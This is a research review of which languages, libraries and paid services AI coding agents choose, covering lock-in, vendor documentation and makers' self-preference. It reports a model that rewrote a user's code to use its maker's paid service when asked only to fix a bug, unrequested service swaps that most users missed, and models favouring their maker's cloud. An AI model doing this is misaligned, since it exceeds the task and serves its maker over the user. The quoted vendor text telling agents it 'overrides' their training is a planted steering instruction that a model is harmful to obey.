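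Twist and colleagues conclude that the models prefer older, established libraries to newer ones with more momentum, which they measure by growth in GitHub stars (bookmarks that any user of the site can give a project). The conclusion fits Flask and pandas better than the study's other two examples. The models preferred Dask, which dates from 2015, to Celery, which dates from 2009 and has more stars. Plotly, a charting library that the models almost never used, is only two years younger than Matplotlib.

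Stars are also a weak measure because they record interest rather than use, as Twist and colleagues acknowledge. The star counts ran to December 2024, at least five months after every model's training data ended, so they include stars that newer libraries gained too late for the models to have learned about.

### Recommending one language and writing in another

When nobody named a programming language, the models wrote Python for 90% to 97% of short problems from six benchmarks. Python is a sensible choice for a short exercise, so Twist and colleagues also wrote five project descriptions that suit other languages better, such as a low-latency trading platform and a high-performance web server. Python runs more slowly than compiled languages such as C++ and Rust, and it is poor at doing several computations at once. It was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model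 and project, and JavaScript was in eight. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust.

Twist and colleagues then asked the models to rank the best languages for the same five projects. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and project (83%), the language a model ranked first was not the one it had used most. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first and the other ranked Rust first, yet seven wrote mostly Python and one mostly Java. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini ranked Go first and Python eighth, but it used JavaScript in 73% of its answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%.

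Twist and colleagues closed much of this gap by adding one instruction to the request. They repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, telling the models to think step by step about the language, double-check the choice, or rank the languages before writing. The first-ranked language had been the most used in 3 of these two models' 10 original combinations. With the added instructions, it was the most used in 23 of 30. GPT-4o-mini had written every trading platform in Python, but wrote every one in C++ when it had to rank the languages first. The models could choose a better-suited language, but usually did not when simply asked for code. Many current models reason at length before they write, which may have narrowed the gap.

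Raising the temperature helped much less. The same two models repeated the five projects at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and the leading language never changed. This makes temperature a less convincing explanation for why the open models were more consistent in the library test, although this experiment tested only language choice. Qwen-2.5-Coder had originally written the parallel processing library in C++ all 100 times, but in the repeat it wrote mostly Python at every temperature, and this difference is unexplained. Getting the same answer 100 times can therefore make a model's preference look more settled than it is.

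The 83% figure applies only to languages, on projects that Twist and colleagues picked because Python suited them badly. They also report low consistency between the libraries models recommend and those they use, but they measured it with Kendall's τ, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. That score is not very informative when a model uses only one library. Every model ranked SQLAlchemy first for databases and used it almost every time, yet none of those comparisons reached statistical significance. In the published rankings, a model's first-ranked library was also the main library it used most, or tied for that position, in 31 of the 40 combinations. The exceptions include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recommended FastAPI but used Flask three times as often.

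Models show a similar inconsistency in their preferences about code style. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of solutions to the same task, first as descriptions and then as code. The solutions differed in style, such as complexity and commenting. Models often preferred one solution from its description and the other from its code, and many of the consistent models simply favoured whichever option came in a particular position. Asking models which library they would recommend may therefore be a poor guide to the code they write.

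### Whether the imports install and run

Twist and colleagues counted imports but did not check whether users could install the libraries. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) checked this in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* using 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. They gave six models, mostly from 2024, only the title and text of each question. The answers imported 87 distinct libraries, of which 47 were external, 36 belonged to Python's standard library and 4 matched neither group.

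All six models imported more external libraries than standard ones, even though they were not told to use external libraries. Each model used 26 to 35 external libraries, nearly as many as in Twist and colleagues' test, which had about five times as many tasks. This is further evidence that the variety of libraries depends heavily on the variety of tasks. However, these results are not a clean measure of the models' own preferences, because people who post on Stack Overflow often name the library they are struggling with.

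The median external library was almost eight years old, had about 7,000 GitHub stars and was a dependency of 1,140 other projects. Latendresse and colleagues also tried 71 questions from a newer collection, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The libraries were again old and popular and did not differ statistically significantly from the first set, though a moderate difference could go undetected in samples this small.

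The models invented none of the four unmatched names. Three were import names that differ from the name a user must install. A program that reads images, for example, imports `cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`. The fourth was part of a larger library. The models used such mismatched names in 24 answers and gave an installation command in only 5 of them. An experienced developer would recognise the problem, but the gym owner would see an error message. A name can also exist in the registry and still be the wrong package. The models import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, but the registry's package of that name is deprecated.

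Latendresse and colleagues checked library names against the registry but did not run the code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested code that ten models wrote for 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks, using prompts that asked for each library's name and version number. When the models wrote the versions beside the imports, 20% to 63% of the results, depending on the model, installed and passed an automatic check of how the code used the library. Failed installations were the main problem. Between 6% and 49% passed tests that ran the program.

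Further experiments traced these failures to the version numbers, not the quality of the code. Installing a library without specifying a version normally gets the latest compatible release, so users who do that should expect much better results. Wang and colleagues also balanced their sample so that rarely used libraries appeared about as often as common ones, which probably made the tasks harder than everyday work.

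### Models from 2026

Newer models sometimes choose newer tools over older ones. In *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, 35 open-ended questions about Python tools. They asked each question three times in each of three existing projects. Ruff, which checks and formats code, and uv, which installs packages, together made up 75% of the 627 picks they could classify. Ruff accounted for all the picks for checking code and 93% of those for formatting it. In one answer, Claude Code called the older formatter Black the most popular but recommended Ruff for most new projects.

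Use of both tools grew very quickly in 2024 and 2025, and Ong and Vikati describe them as already the default among Python developers. The agents' choices had caught up with a change in the market, but the test can't show whether the agents helped to cause it. Several questions asked for the "best" or most "modern" tool, which favours newer ones. The test also recorded what the agents recommended, which isn't always what a model uses.

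In a broader 2026 test by Amplifying, Claude Code always chose FastAPI as the web framework. However, the test's Python project already used FastAPI, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually follow existing code. Tests with an empty prompt, like those of Twist and colleagues, avoid this problem but apply mainly to new projects.

Rust has also become more common than the older results suggest. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that Rust was far more common than Java in projects where agents were already ubiquitous. The study suggests that Rust suits agents because its compiler reports many errors before the program runs. But the language of a finished project doesn't show whether a user asked for Rust or an agent chose it.

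Agents may also vary more in the rest of a project than in its main framework. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) compared the dependencies that three agents declared for the same 50 tasks in four programming languages. Agreement between the agents' lists was as low as 7%, and a single agent rarely produced the same list twice. However, one version of the prompt also asked for every indirect dependency, so two projects built on the same framework could have very different lists. Agents whose full lists differ could still agree strongly on the few libraries that are hard to replace.

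### The case for the standard choice

Twist and colleagues also describe benefits of these habits. Python is concise and readable for beginners and experts. Programs that use established, actively maintained libraries tend to be more reliable, and code built from common parts is easier to move between computers, reproduce and teach from. Latendresse and colleagues' data support part of this. The median external library in their study depended on only one other and published a new version roughly every six or seven weeks. Of the 181 licences they counted across the six models' choices, 164 were permissive, so companies can use the code with few conditions.

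Neither study measured whether the standard choice gives better results. Flask would probably serve the gym owner well, since a small booking page doesn't need much speed and any Python developer hired to repair it is likely to know the framework. But the maker of a newer framework would lose a possible first user, and the gym owner would have no reason to notice.

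## Which commercial services coding agents install

Commercial services earn money when an agent picks them, whereas most libraries are free and may earn their makers nothing. The payment company behind the gym owner's page takes a cut of every booking, and the hosting company can charge for as long as the page is online. Vendors therefore want to know which services agents pick and why.

Two large studies of this question come from firms that sell to those vendors. Amplifying, which ran the tests of Python tools described earlier, sells private benchmarks of how often agents pick a client's product and tests whether changes to a client's documentation help agents. Armature, a start-up from 2026, opens its study with a disclaimer that it sells "growth services to dev tools". Y Combinator, an investor in the company, says in its profile, *Armature*, that the firm tests how agents use clients'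 products and compares them with competitors' products. Both firms benefit if vendors believe that agents' choices matter a great deal and that vendors can change them. Their interpretations therefore deserve closer checking than their counts, which readers can check against the answers both firms have published.

### Claude Code's favourites

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested Claude Code in four small new projects: a web application built with Next.js, a web page built with React, a data service in Python and a command-line tool. For each of 20 categories, such as payments, email and hosting, they worded a request five ways without naming a product. One wording was "how do i deploy this?" Three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered every request three times, giving 2,430 answers.

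Other instances of Claude Code read the answers and extracted a main pick from 2,073 of them. In more than half of the remaining 357, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission instead of choosing. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand and found about 85% correct. The extractions are accurate enough to show that Stripe leads in payments, but not to rank two products a couple of points apart. The counts also include recommendations that Claude Code had not yet carried out.

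In some categories, Claude Code chose the same product at least 90% of the time. It chose GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically when it changes, in 152 of 162 picks (94%). It chose Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 picks (91%), and shadcn/ui, a free set of ready-made interface parts, in 64 of 71 (90%). For hosting, it chose Vercel in all 86 picks for the two website projects and Railway, a smaller hosting company, in most picks for the Python project. It never chose the big cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) for hosting. Its most common choice overall was to write the feature itself instead of using a product, which it did in 252 cases (12%).

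The type of project strongly influenced which service Claude Code chose. One reason it gave for recommending Vercel's paid hosting was that Vercel makes Next.js, a free framework. An assistant that starts the gym owner's page in Next.js has therefore almost settled where the owner will host it. In the Next.js project, Claude Code also chose the email service Resend in 88% of its picks, while in Python it most often wrote its own email code. Defaulting to a free framework can therefore bring paying customers to several companies.

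### Changes between models

Different models favoured different tools. For a library that connects JavaScript code to a database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma (2019) in 11 of 14 answers and Drizzle (2022) in the other three. Opus 4.5 picked Prisma in 6 of 15, and Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle all 15 times. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always picked the long-established Celery, while Opus 4.6 never did.

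Ong and Vikati call this pattern a "recency gradient" and suggest that newer training data produced it. Amplifying's later work weakens that explanation because it lists the same knowledge cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. The models may still have seen different amounts of recent code, and they differ in size and post-training. Some of the shifts are very small. Among JavaScript tools for background jobs, BullMQ (2019) first led Inngest (2022) by five answers to four, and then Inngest led by the same score.

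Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data ran to January 2026. Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time. It still chose shadcn/ui in every Next.js answer, but switched to a rival, Mantine, in every answer for the React project. The share of features it wrote itself rose to 21%. In the Python project, it mostly connected to databases with the older SQLAlchemy (2006), whereas the February models had mostly used SQLModel (2021), which is built on SQLAlchemy.

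Amplifying compared the tools that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 chose for 248 requests. The two models have the same training cutoff but chose the same tool only 80% of the time, so popularity in the training data doesn't fully determine the choice.

### Three agents and a simulated customer

Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) covers more agents and a wider range of projects. Armature collected statistics from thousands of public GitHub repositories and adjusted them to account for start-ups publishing more of their code than large companies do. It then had coding agents build 75 imitation projects, in ten programming languages, to match the adjusted statistics. It also made versions of these projects with an outside service removed, so that an agent would have to choose one. The requests imitated four kinds of user, from a beginner who describes only a symptom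 to an engineer at a large company who lists legal and purchasing rules.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, simulated the user. It let the agent study the project and recommend a service, then accepted the first recommendation or told the agent to implement whichever option it thought best. Armature added this step after finding that agents told to finish the job without asking questions tended to build everything themselves, since nobody could authorise an outside service. With a simulated user, the leading products and the cloud providers' built-in services became less dominant. For file storage, the agent began to choose Cloudflare's R2 in sessions where it had always used Amazon's S3. Agents that work unattended may therefore favour established services more than Armature's published results suggest.

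All three agents picked the same tool in only 42% of the groups of comparable sessions. To add a voice agent to a product, for example, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Chance explains part of this disagreement, since three runs of the same model on the same request agreed only 73% of the time in Ong and Vikati's test.

In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found a similar split using different requests. Codex and Claude Code had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in 6 of those 7 it was custom code. Some of the widest gaps were over products that the agents' makers own. Disagreement between agents helps smaller vendors, because one agent may default to a product that another ignores. But it gives Stripe's competitors little help, since Armature's three agents chose Stripe in about nine of ten payment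 cases.

The agents also used the web differently. Codex searched it in 94% of sessions, Cursor in two thirds and Claude Code in about 30%. When Claude Code did search, it read three times as many pages as Codex. Codex restricted nine out of ten of its queries, for example to sites it treated as reliable or to a single vendor's site. An agent can check a price or a feature by searching one vendor's site, but it can't discover competitors that way.

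Searching also gives vendors influence, because they write much of what the agent reads. Ong published one answer in which Codex recommended the search service Algolia and cited seven pages. All seven came from the makers of the products being compared, including three from Algolia.

### The judge and the missing sessions

A second instance of Gemini 3.7 Flash identified the winner of each session from the conversation and the changed code, and decided whether the session was valid. Armature published 5,292 of its 16,893 sessions (31%), covering 51 of the 75 projects. It describes these as valid and ready to publish and may release others later, so the unpublished sessions are probably a mix of rejected ones and ones that need more work.

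A model can fairly easily identify which product ended up in the code, but deciding which sessions to count is harder and can skew the results. The judge rejected sessions in which the project "pre-chose" a provider. If an agent picks an Amazon service because the rest of the project runs on Amazon, and the judge treats this as bias and discards the session, the published data omits one of the ordinary ways in which incumbents win. The rule makes sense for measuring an agent's own preferences, but real projects contain many such earlier choices.

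The judge also rejected sessions that did not end in a complete solution. For monitoring, it did not accept OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, unless the agent also chose a platform to receive the data. Such rules may help to explain why the two firms' database results differ so much. Neon received 66% of database picks in Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a summary of Armature's data, but none in Amplifying's July test. Neon sells hosting for PostgreSQL, a free database from the 1990s. Fable 5 usually picked PostgreSQL and left the host for later, though it named Neon as a possible host in about a third of its answers. The same behaviour can therefore count as choosing an old technology or a young company's service, depending on what a study accepts as a complete choice.

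If Armature kept 31% of its database sessions, the same as its overall rate, Neon's share of all database sessions could be anywhere from 21%, if it won none of the missing ones, to 89%, if it won all of them. Neither extreme is likely, and many missing sessions may have had no winner. But Neon's 66% share of the kept sessions depends on the judge's decisions as well as on the agents' preferences.

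### No human comparison

Both studies show which service an agent picks when several would do the job, and how that pick changes with the agent, project and request. They can't show what the same users would have picked without an agent. Neither firm gave the tasks to human developers, and Armature's simulated user never preferred a different product. Stripe's 91% could mean that agents amplify its lead, or that they pick what most developers would have picked anyway. Armature had statistics on services used in real repositories, but these mix recent choices with ones made years ago.

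There is little evidence on how often people choose the same services. According to the headline of The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do*, agents and people choose that platform at similar rates. If so, agents would be reflecting Vercel's popularity rather than amplifying it, even though they chose it for every website in Amplifying's first test. Vercel said in April 2026, in a statement quoted by Armature, that agents started over 30% of its deployments. That figure measures how often agents publish a new version of a site, and many of those sites may belong to people who had already chosen Vercel.

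### Old and new winners

The products Claude Code chooses most are often newer than the best-known ones in their categories. The shares below come from Amplifying's February and July tests, with all projects combined.

| Category | Leading pick in February | February share | July share (Fable 5) | Launched | An older rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% | 100% | 2018 | Jenkins (2011) |
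| Payments | Stripe | 91% | 100% | 2011 | PayPal (1998) |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% | 52% | 2023 | Material UI (2014) |
| Hosting | Vercel | 77% | 50% | 2015 | Amazon Web Services (2006) |
| Email | Resend | 63% | 52% | 2023 | SendGrid (2009) |
| Testing tools | Vitest | 59% | 59% | 2021 | Jest (2014) |

None of these older rivals won more than 7% of the February picks in its category. This is evidence against the simplest version of the entrenchment worry, in which agents favour whatever has accumulated the most code. Pinggy also reports that in Armature's sessions, the agents mentioned PayPal 139 times and never picked it, and picked the hosting company Netlify 6 times in 152 mentions. Enterprise DNA, a weaker secondary source, reports that Neon beat Supabase even though Supabase has three times as many mentions in training data. That figure must be an estimate, because nobody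 outside the labs can count those mentions directly.

However, a younger product may already be well established. Stripe and GitHub Actions were already very widely used, and shadcn/ui and Vitest were spreading quickly, before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The newest products in the table came out in 2023, at least two years before the first three models' cutoff. Claude Code's choices therefore suggest that it lags a few years behind new products, not that it permanently favors the oldest tool. The tests don't show how it would treat a service released in 2026, the kind of newcomer that such a delay would hurt most.

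Project type matters here too. Amplifying's projects are small, new and mostly in JavaScript, where young companies are popular. Agents chose the large cloud providers more often in Armature's wider range of projects. Amazon's S3 got 45% of the storage picks, and Microsoft and Google got about 20% each. For email, Resend led in TypeScript projects, SendGrid led in Python and a Microsoft service led in Java.

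### Writing for agents

Vendors now write documentation for agents as well as for people. Neon has a version of its home page that addresses agents and says it "overrides anything you recall about Neon from training". The page tells agents how to install Neon's tools once the user gives permission. It gives a command that creates a database without an account, and a person can claim the database later.

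That command removes an obstacle that led Fable 5 to pass over Neon's rival Supabase in one July answer. Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It organised the code so that the user could switch to Supabase by replacing one file.

Neon also reaches agents in two other common ways. One is a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The other is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents operate outside services. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports Neon's own figures, in which calls to its server have grown about 14% a week since August 2026, doubling roughly every five weeks. This growth is mostly among agents whose users have already connected them to Neon.

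In *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026), Stripe measured the effect of its own guidance on 14 combinations of model and agent, using 69 tasks such as building a checkout page or splitting payments in a marketplace. Stripe's plugin raised every combination's average score by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, and web searches fell by 96%. Stripe assumed in the test that the customer wanted its service, so the results don't show whether the guidance wins customers. The fall in searches could still help Stripe keep customers, since an agent that searches less is less likely to come across a rival.

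There is less evidence that better documentation changes which service an agent picks. According to Pinggy, Armature found that agents often chose Postmark over Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan keeps records for one day. In several sessions they rejected Supabase because it bundled too many features. But Fable 5 gave bundling as a reason to choose PostHog for feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The reason a model gives may also not be what caused its choice. A better test would randomly assign agents different versions of a vendor's documentation and count how often they pick that vendor.

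Some of these methods take little time or money. Ong estimates that any team can publish a skill in days, or an MCP server and documentation suited to agents in weeks. At Stripe's published cost per run, all its tests would have used about $8,000 worth of model time, though designing them took skilled staff. New tools can also work well once someone asks for them. Simon Willison had expected agents to push people towards well-known technology, but in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026) he describes excellent results with brand-new tools after telling the agent to read their instructions first. He adds that which tools an agent recommends is a separate question.

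Other advantages take time or money. Ong expects a product to need months or years to build a presence in training data, and says that a place in a model maker's recommended defaults requires scale. He notes that Vercel uses all of these channels at once. Free plans and databases that need no account cost the vendor money for every user who never pays. Neon, which belongs to the data company Databricks, can afford this more easily than a new company or a volunteer project. Such offers resemble the early bargains that Farrell and Klemperer describe.

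Documentation also helps only if the agent reads it, and an agent usually reads a vendor's pages because it is already considering that vendor. A newcomer missing from the training data needs the user to name it or the agent to search the whole category. Armature found that Claude Code searched the web in about 80% of sessions in recent categories, such as sandboxes for running code. Newcomers may therefore have their best chance in markets too new to have a well-known leader.

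## Models that favour their maker's own cloud

Some companies that make coding models also sell the cloud services that programs run on. Google offers Gemini and Google Cloud, Amazon offers the Nova models and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft, which runs Azure, is a long-standing partner of OpenAI. These companies would gain customers if their models chose their services by default. Ong noticed that some of the widest gaps between Codex and Claude Code concerned products that the agents' makers own, but the two agents differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that ownership is the reason.

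A model may also choose its maker's cloud simply because that cloud is popular, so a fair test has to compare it with models that learned about the same market but whose makers have no stake in the choice.

### Unrequested replacements

One researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a bug in a speech-recognition program that used Dragonfly, an open-source tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service instead. GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. After this incident, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from six makers, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 scenarios such as speech recognition, sending email and cloud hosting. Each scenario had at least five suitable services from different providers. The models either wrote new code or were given code that already used one of the services and asked to debug it, translate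 it from Python to Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused parts. This gave about 590,000 usable answers.

For new code, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly everything. The median was 0.80, which is the score if two of ten providers split all the answers evenly. DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition answers. The models therefore have strong favourites, but human developers might concentrate on a few providers too.

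Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had services for 15 of the scenarios. Gemini preferred Google in 8 of them, while most other models leaned towards Amazon. However, Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, even though Meta had no cloud business to promote, and OpenAI's models rarely preferred Microsoft. For cloud hosting, over 30% of the generated code used Amazon, close to its 32% share of the cloud market. Only 2% used Azure, far below its 23% share. This comparison may have been distorted because the prompt for new code asked for "open-source services", an odd description of paid hosting.

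When the user supplied code, the models replaced its service with another provider's in 2.0% of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, in 3.9%. Replacements were rare when the task was adding tests or features (0.3%) and most common in debugging and translation. Some replacements in translation were probably unavoidable, because some Python libraries have no Java version. Google was the most common new provider, but it accounted for only 15% of replacements. In a small test, 87% of participants did not notice that the model had changed the service.

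Zhang and colleagues also tried different prompts on a smaller set of requests, chosen to include many cases known to trigger replacements. Telling the model to use the service already in the code cut the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10%. Asking it to be fair and objective raised the rate to about 44%. A user who wants to keep a service is therefore better off naming it in the prompt.

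### How VIBench measures a preference for the maker

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison group. Its benchmark, VIBench, has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as storing files, translating text or passing messages between programs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba offer a suitable service for all 20 scenarios, and IBM for 18.

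Ten of the models are linked to one of these companies, with two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as Microsoft's because the two companies are partners. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, are controls whose makers own none of the five clouds.

Each scenario has four small tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, a half-written program with gaps, and a request followed by a list of suitable services. The plain request calls for "one concrete third-party managed service or hosted API" without naming one. Every model answered each version five times, for a total of 15,600 single responses.

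The agent test used ten of the models, including all three controls. In each run, an agent received one request for a ten-file project and could use tools and work through several steps. Four files repeated the scenario's four small tasks, two held shared helper code, and four did unrelated jobs. In the messaging scenario, for example, the unrelated files summarised results, checked text for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. Each model attempted both forms of the twenty scenarios five times, for 2,000 runs in total.

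A program then searched each file for the names of providers' libraries and services. If a file used two providers, each got half a point. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand, and the program matched their final labels 99% of the time. They had adjusted the program using those same labels, so it is probably a little less accurate on other outputs.

The measure is the share of a model's output that uses its maker's services, minus the three controls' average share for the same services. In single responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google 47.0% of the time. The controls used Google 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%, so Gemini's score is +18.8 percentage points. The table gives the scores for the seven models in both tests, with small differences from rounding.

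| Model (linked cloud) | Single responses: own share | Controls | Difference | Agent runs: own share | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | 71.4% | 32.2% | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | 48.5% | 32.2% | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | 53.1% | 22.3% | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Microsoft) | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | 38.1% | 19.9% | +18.2 |
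| GPT-5.4 (Microsoft) | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 | 26.8% | 19.9% | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | 4.4% | 1.2% | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |

### What the scores mean

In single responses, six of the ten linked models favoured their maker's cloud by a statistically significant margin, and each of the six used it more often than any control did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite leaned significantly the other way. Nova-2 Lite used Google in 44.7% of its output and Amazon in only 11.8%. A model can have a positive score without usually picking its maker's cloud. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small scored +2.9 but used Google 13 times as often as IBM.

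Nova-2 Lite's results also weaken the evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours its maker's cloud in single responses. Nova-2 Lite is an Amazon model, yet it used Google's services nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so a model can use Google heavily without a commercial link to it. The agent runs are much stronger evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google 71.4% of the time in them, compared with at most 41.8% for any model from another maker.

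All seven linked models scored above zero in the agent runs, but their scores rose for different reasons. Both Gemini models used Google far more often as agents than in single responses. GPT-5.4 used Microsoft slightly less often, and its score rose only because the controls used Microsoft much less often. When Catal and colleagues repeated the agent runs with different agent software, the small scores for the IBM and Alibaba models fell to about zero. The large scores for the Google, Amazon and OpenAI models remained, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's halved.

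The controls are not perfectly neutral either. Their three makers all sell access to their own language models, and one of the 20 scenarios involves calling a language model. If the controls favoured their makers' models in that scenario, the baseline would be too low. A single scenario could shift the average by only a point or two, which matters for the smallest scores but not for Gemini's or Nova Pro's.

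### From the first file to the rest of the project

Catal and colleagues also asked whether the first choice of provider carried over to the rest of the project. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in 149 of the 197 runs where the first file had an identifiable provider. In those runs, Google accounted for 90.3% of the services used in the four unrelated files. The equivalent share was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini with Microsoft's services and 66.1% for Nova Pro with Amazon's.

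Projects end up mostly with one provider, but these percentages don't establish that the first file is the cause. A model that favours Google will use Google in later files whichever provider it used in the first. The request also listed all ten files at once, so the agent could have chosen one provider before writing anything. A better test would assign the first file's provider at random and compare the later files.

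Qwen 3.6 Plus comes closer to such a test because it rarely used Alibaba. It used Alibaba in the first file of only nine runs, but in those runs Alibaba accounted for 77.8% of the later files. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 100%, but the result suggests that agents stick with a provider once they have used it.

A human developer might do the same for good reasons. One provider means one account, one bill and one set of access keys, and its services usually work well together. The gym owner may benefit at first. But if an agent uses Google for the login, the photographs and the confirmation messages, leaving Google later means rewriting all three. Farrell and Klemperer describe this kind of switching cost, which an agent can now create in a few minutes, before the user has thought about any of the choices.

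### Listing the alternatives

Giving models a list of suitable services, so that they didn't have to remember what exists, did not consistently remove the bias. In single responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from +30.9 with the plain request to −3.5 with the list, but Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +16.8 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from +1.0 to +9.1. In agent runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed (+39.3 without the list, +39.1 with it), while Nova Pro's fell from +51.0 to +10.6.

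A list may promote Alibaba's and IBM's services by mentioning them. In agent runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored zero with the plain request and +6.5 with the list.

The order and contents of the list had larger effects. In agent runs, four of the linked models chose their maker's service 67.3% of the time when it came first in the list and 30.2% when it came last. When it was left off the list, they chose it 0.7% of the time, although the request still allowed any provider. Whoever writes the list therefore influences the result far more than the model's own preference does. The writer could be the user's employer, a vendor whose documentation the agent reads, or the company that makes the agent.

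### Behaviour, intent and the missing models

Catal and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour and that the results are not evidence of intent. A model could favour its maker's cloud because its training data included the maker's documentation and internal code, without anyone planning to steer customers. They also note that the services in a scenario differ in popularity, maturity or exact function, which the controls can reduce but not remove. The scenarios use only Python.

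VIBench includes no models from Anthropic or Meta. Anthropic's absence matters most because so much of the evidence on what agents choose comes from Claude Code. Anthropic would also be hard to classify by cloud, since Amazon and Google have both invested in it and sell its models through their clouds. The tested models are also old. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.4 to the GPT-6 family, and Google from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4. Nobody has published the same measurement for the newer models, so the bias could have grown or disappeared.

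### Model makers buy developer tools

Model makers have also been buying tools that developers use alongside the models. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs their packages and tests them. The purchase gave Anthropic control of a tool it already relied on, because Claude Code is distributed as a Bun program, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR*. Anthropic said that Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, and that it wanted Claude to be "the platform of choice for coders".

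In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Astral, subject to regulators' approval. Astral makes Ruff and uv, the Python tools that dominated Ong and Vikati's test, and put the combined downloads of its tools at hundreds of millions a month. OpenAI planned to move Astral's staff into the Codex team and look for ways to make the tools work more smoothly with Codex, and it promised to keep supporting them as open-source projects.

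Both deals could be good for the tools, since a model maker can afford to fund work that helps to sell its agent. Anthropic would also suffer directly if Bun broke. Under the licences, an owner cannot take away the last open version, and other developers could continue from it if they had the money and skill to maintain it. The licences do not stop an owner from making a tool work best with its own agent, or from making its agent choose the tool.

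There is no published evidence that Codex has moved towards Astral's tools or that Claude Code has moved away from them. Claude Code was already recommending Ruff before OpenAI's announcement, so ownership cannot explain that preference. Repeating Ong and Vikati's questions with newer versions of both agents would show whether either shift has happened.

In the largest deal, SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, bought the coding agent Cursor for $60 billion in shares, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Fortune (2026) described the aim as a coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. Cursor said that SpaceX's computing power would let it offer more capable models at lower cost.

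Cursor's appeal had rested partly on offering models from rival companies, and its sale to SpaceX put that choice at risk. Two weeks after the deal closed in August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would withhold its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Musk had broken their contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner.

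OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed Cursor that week to Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models, and it now carries the whole GPT-6 family. Developers lost nothing in the end, and they could have connected their own paid OpenAI accounts during the dispute. Still, for three months their access to OpenAI's models through Cursor depended on a contract between two rivals in which they had no say.

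### Switching and self-preferencing rules

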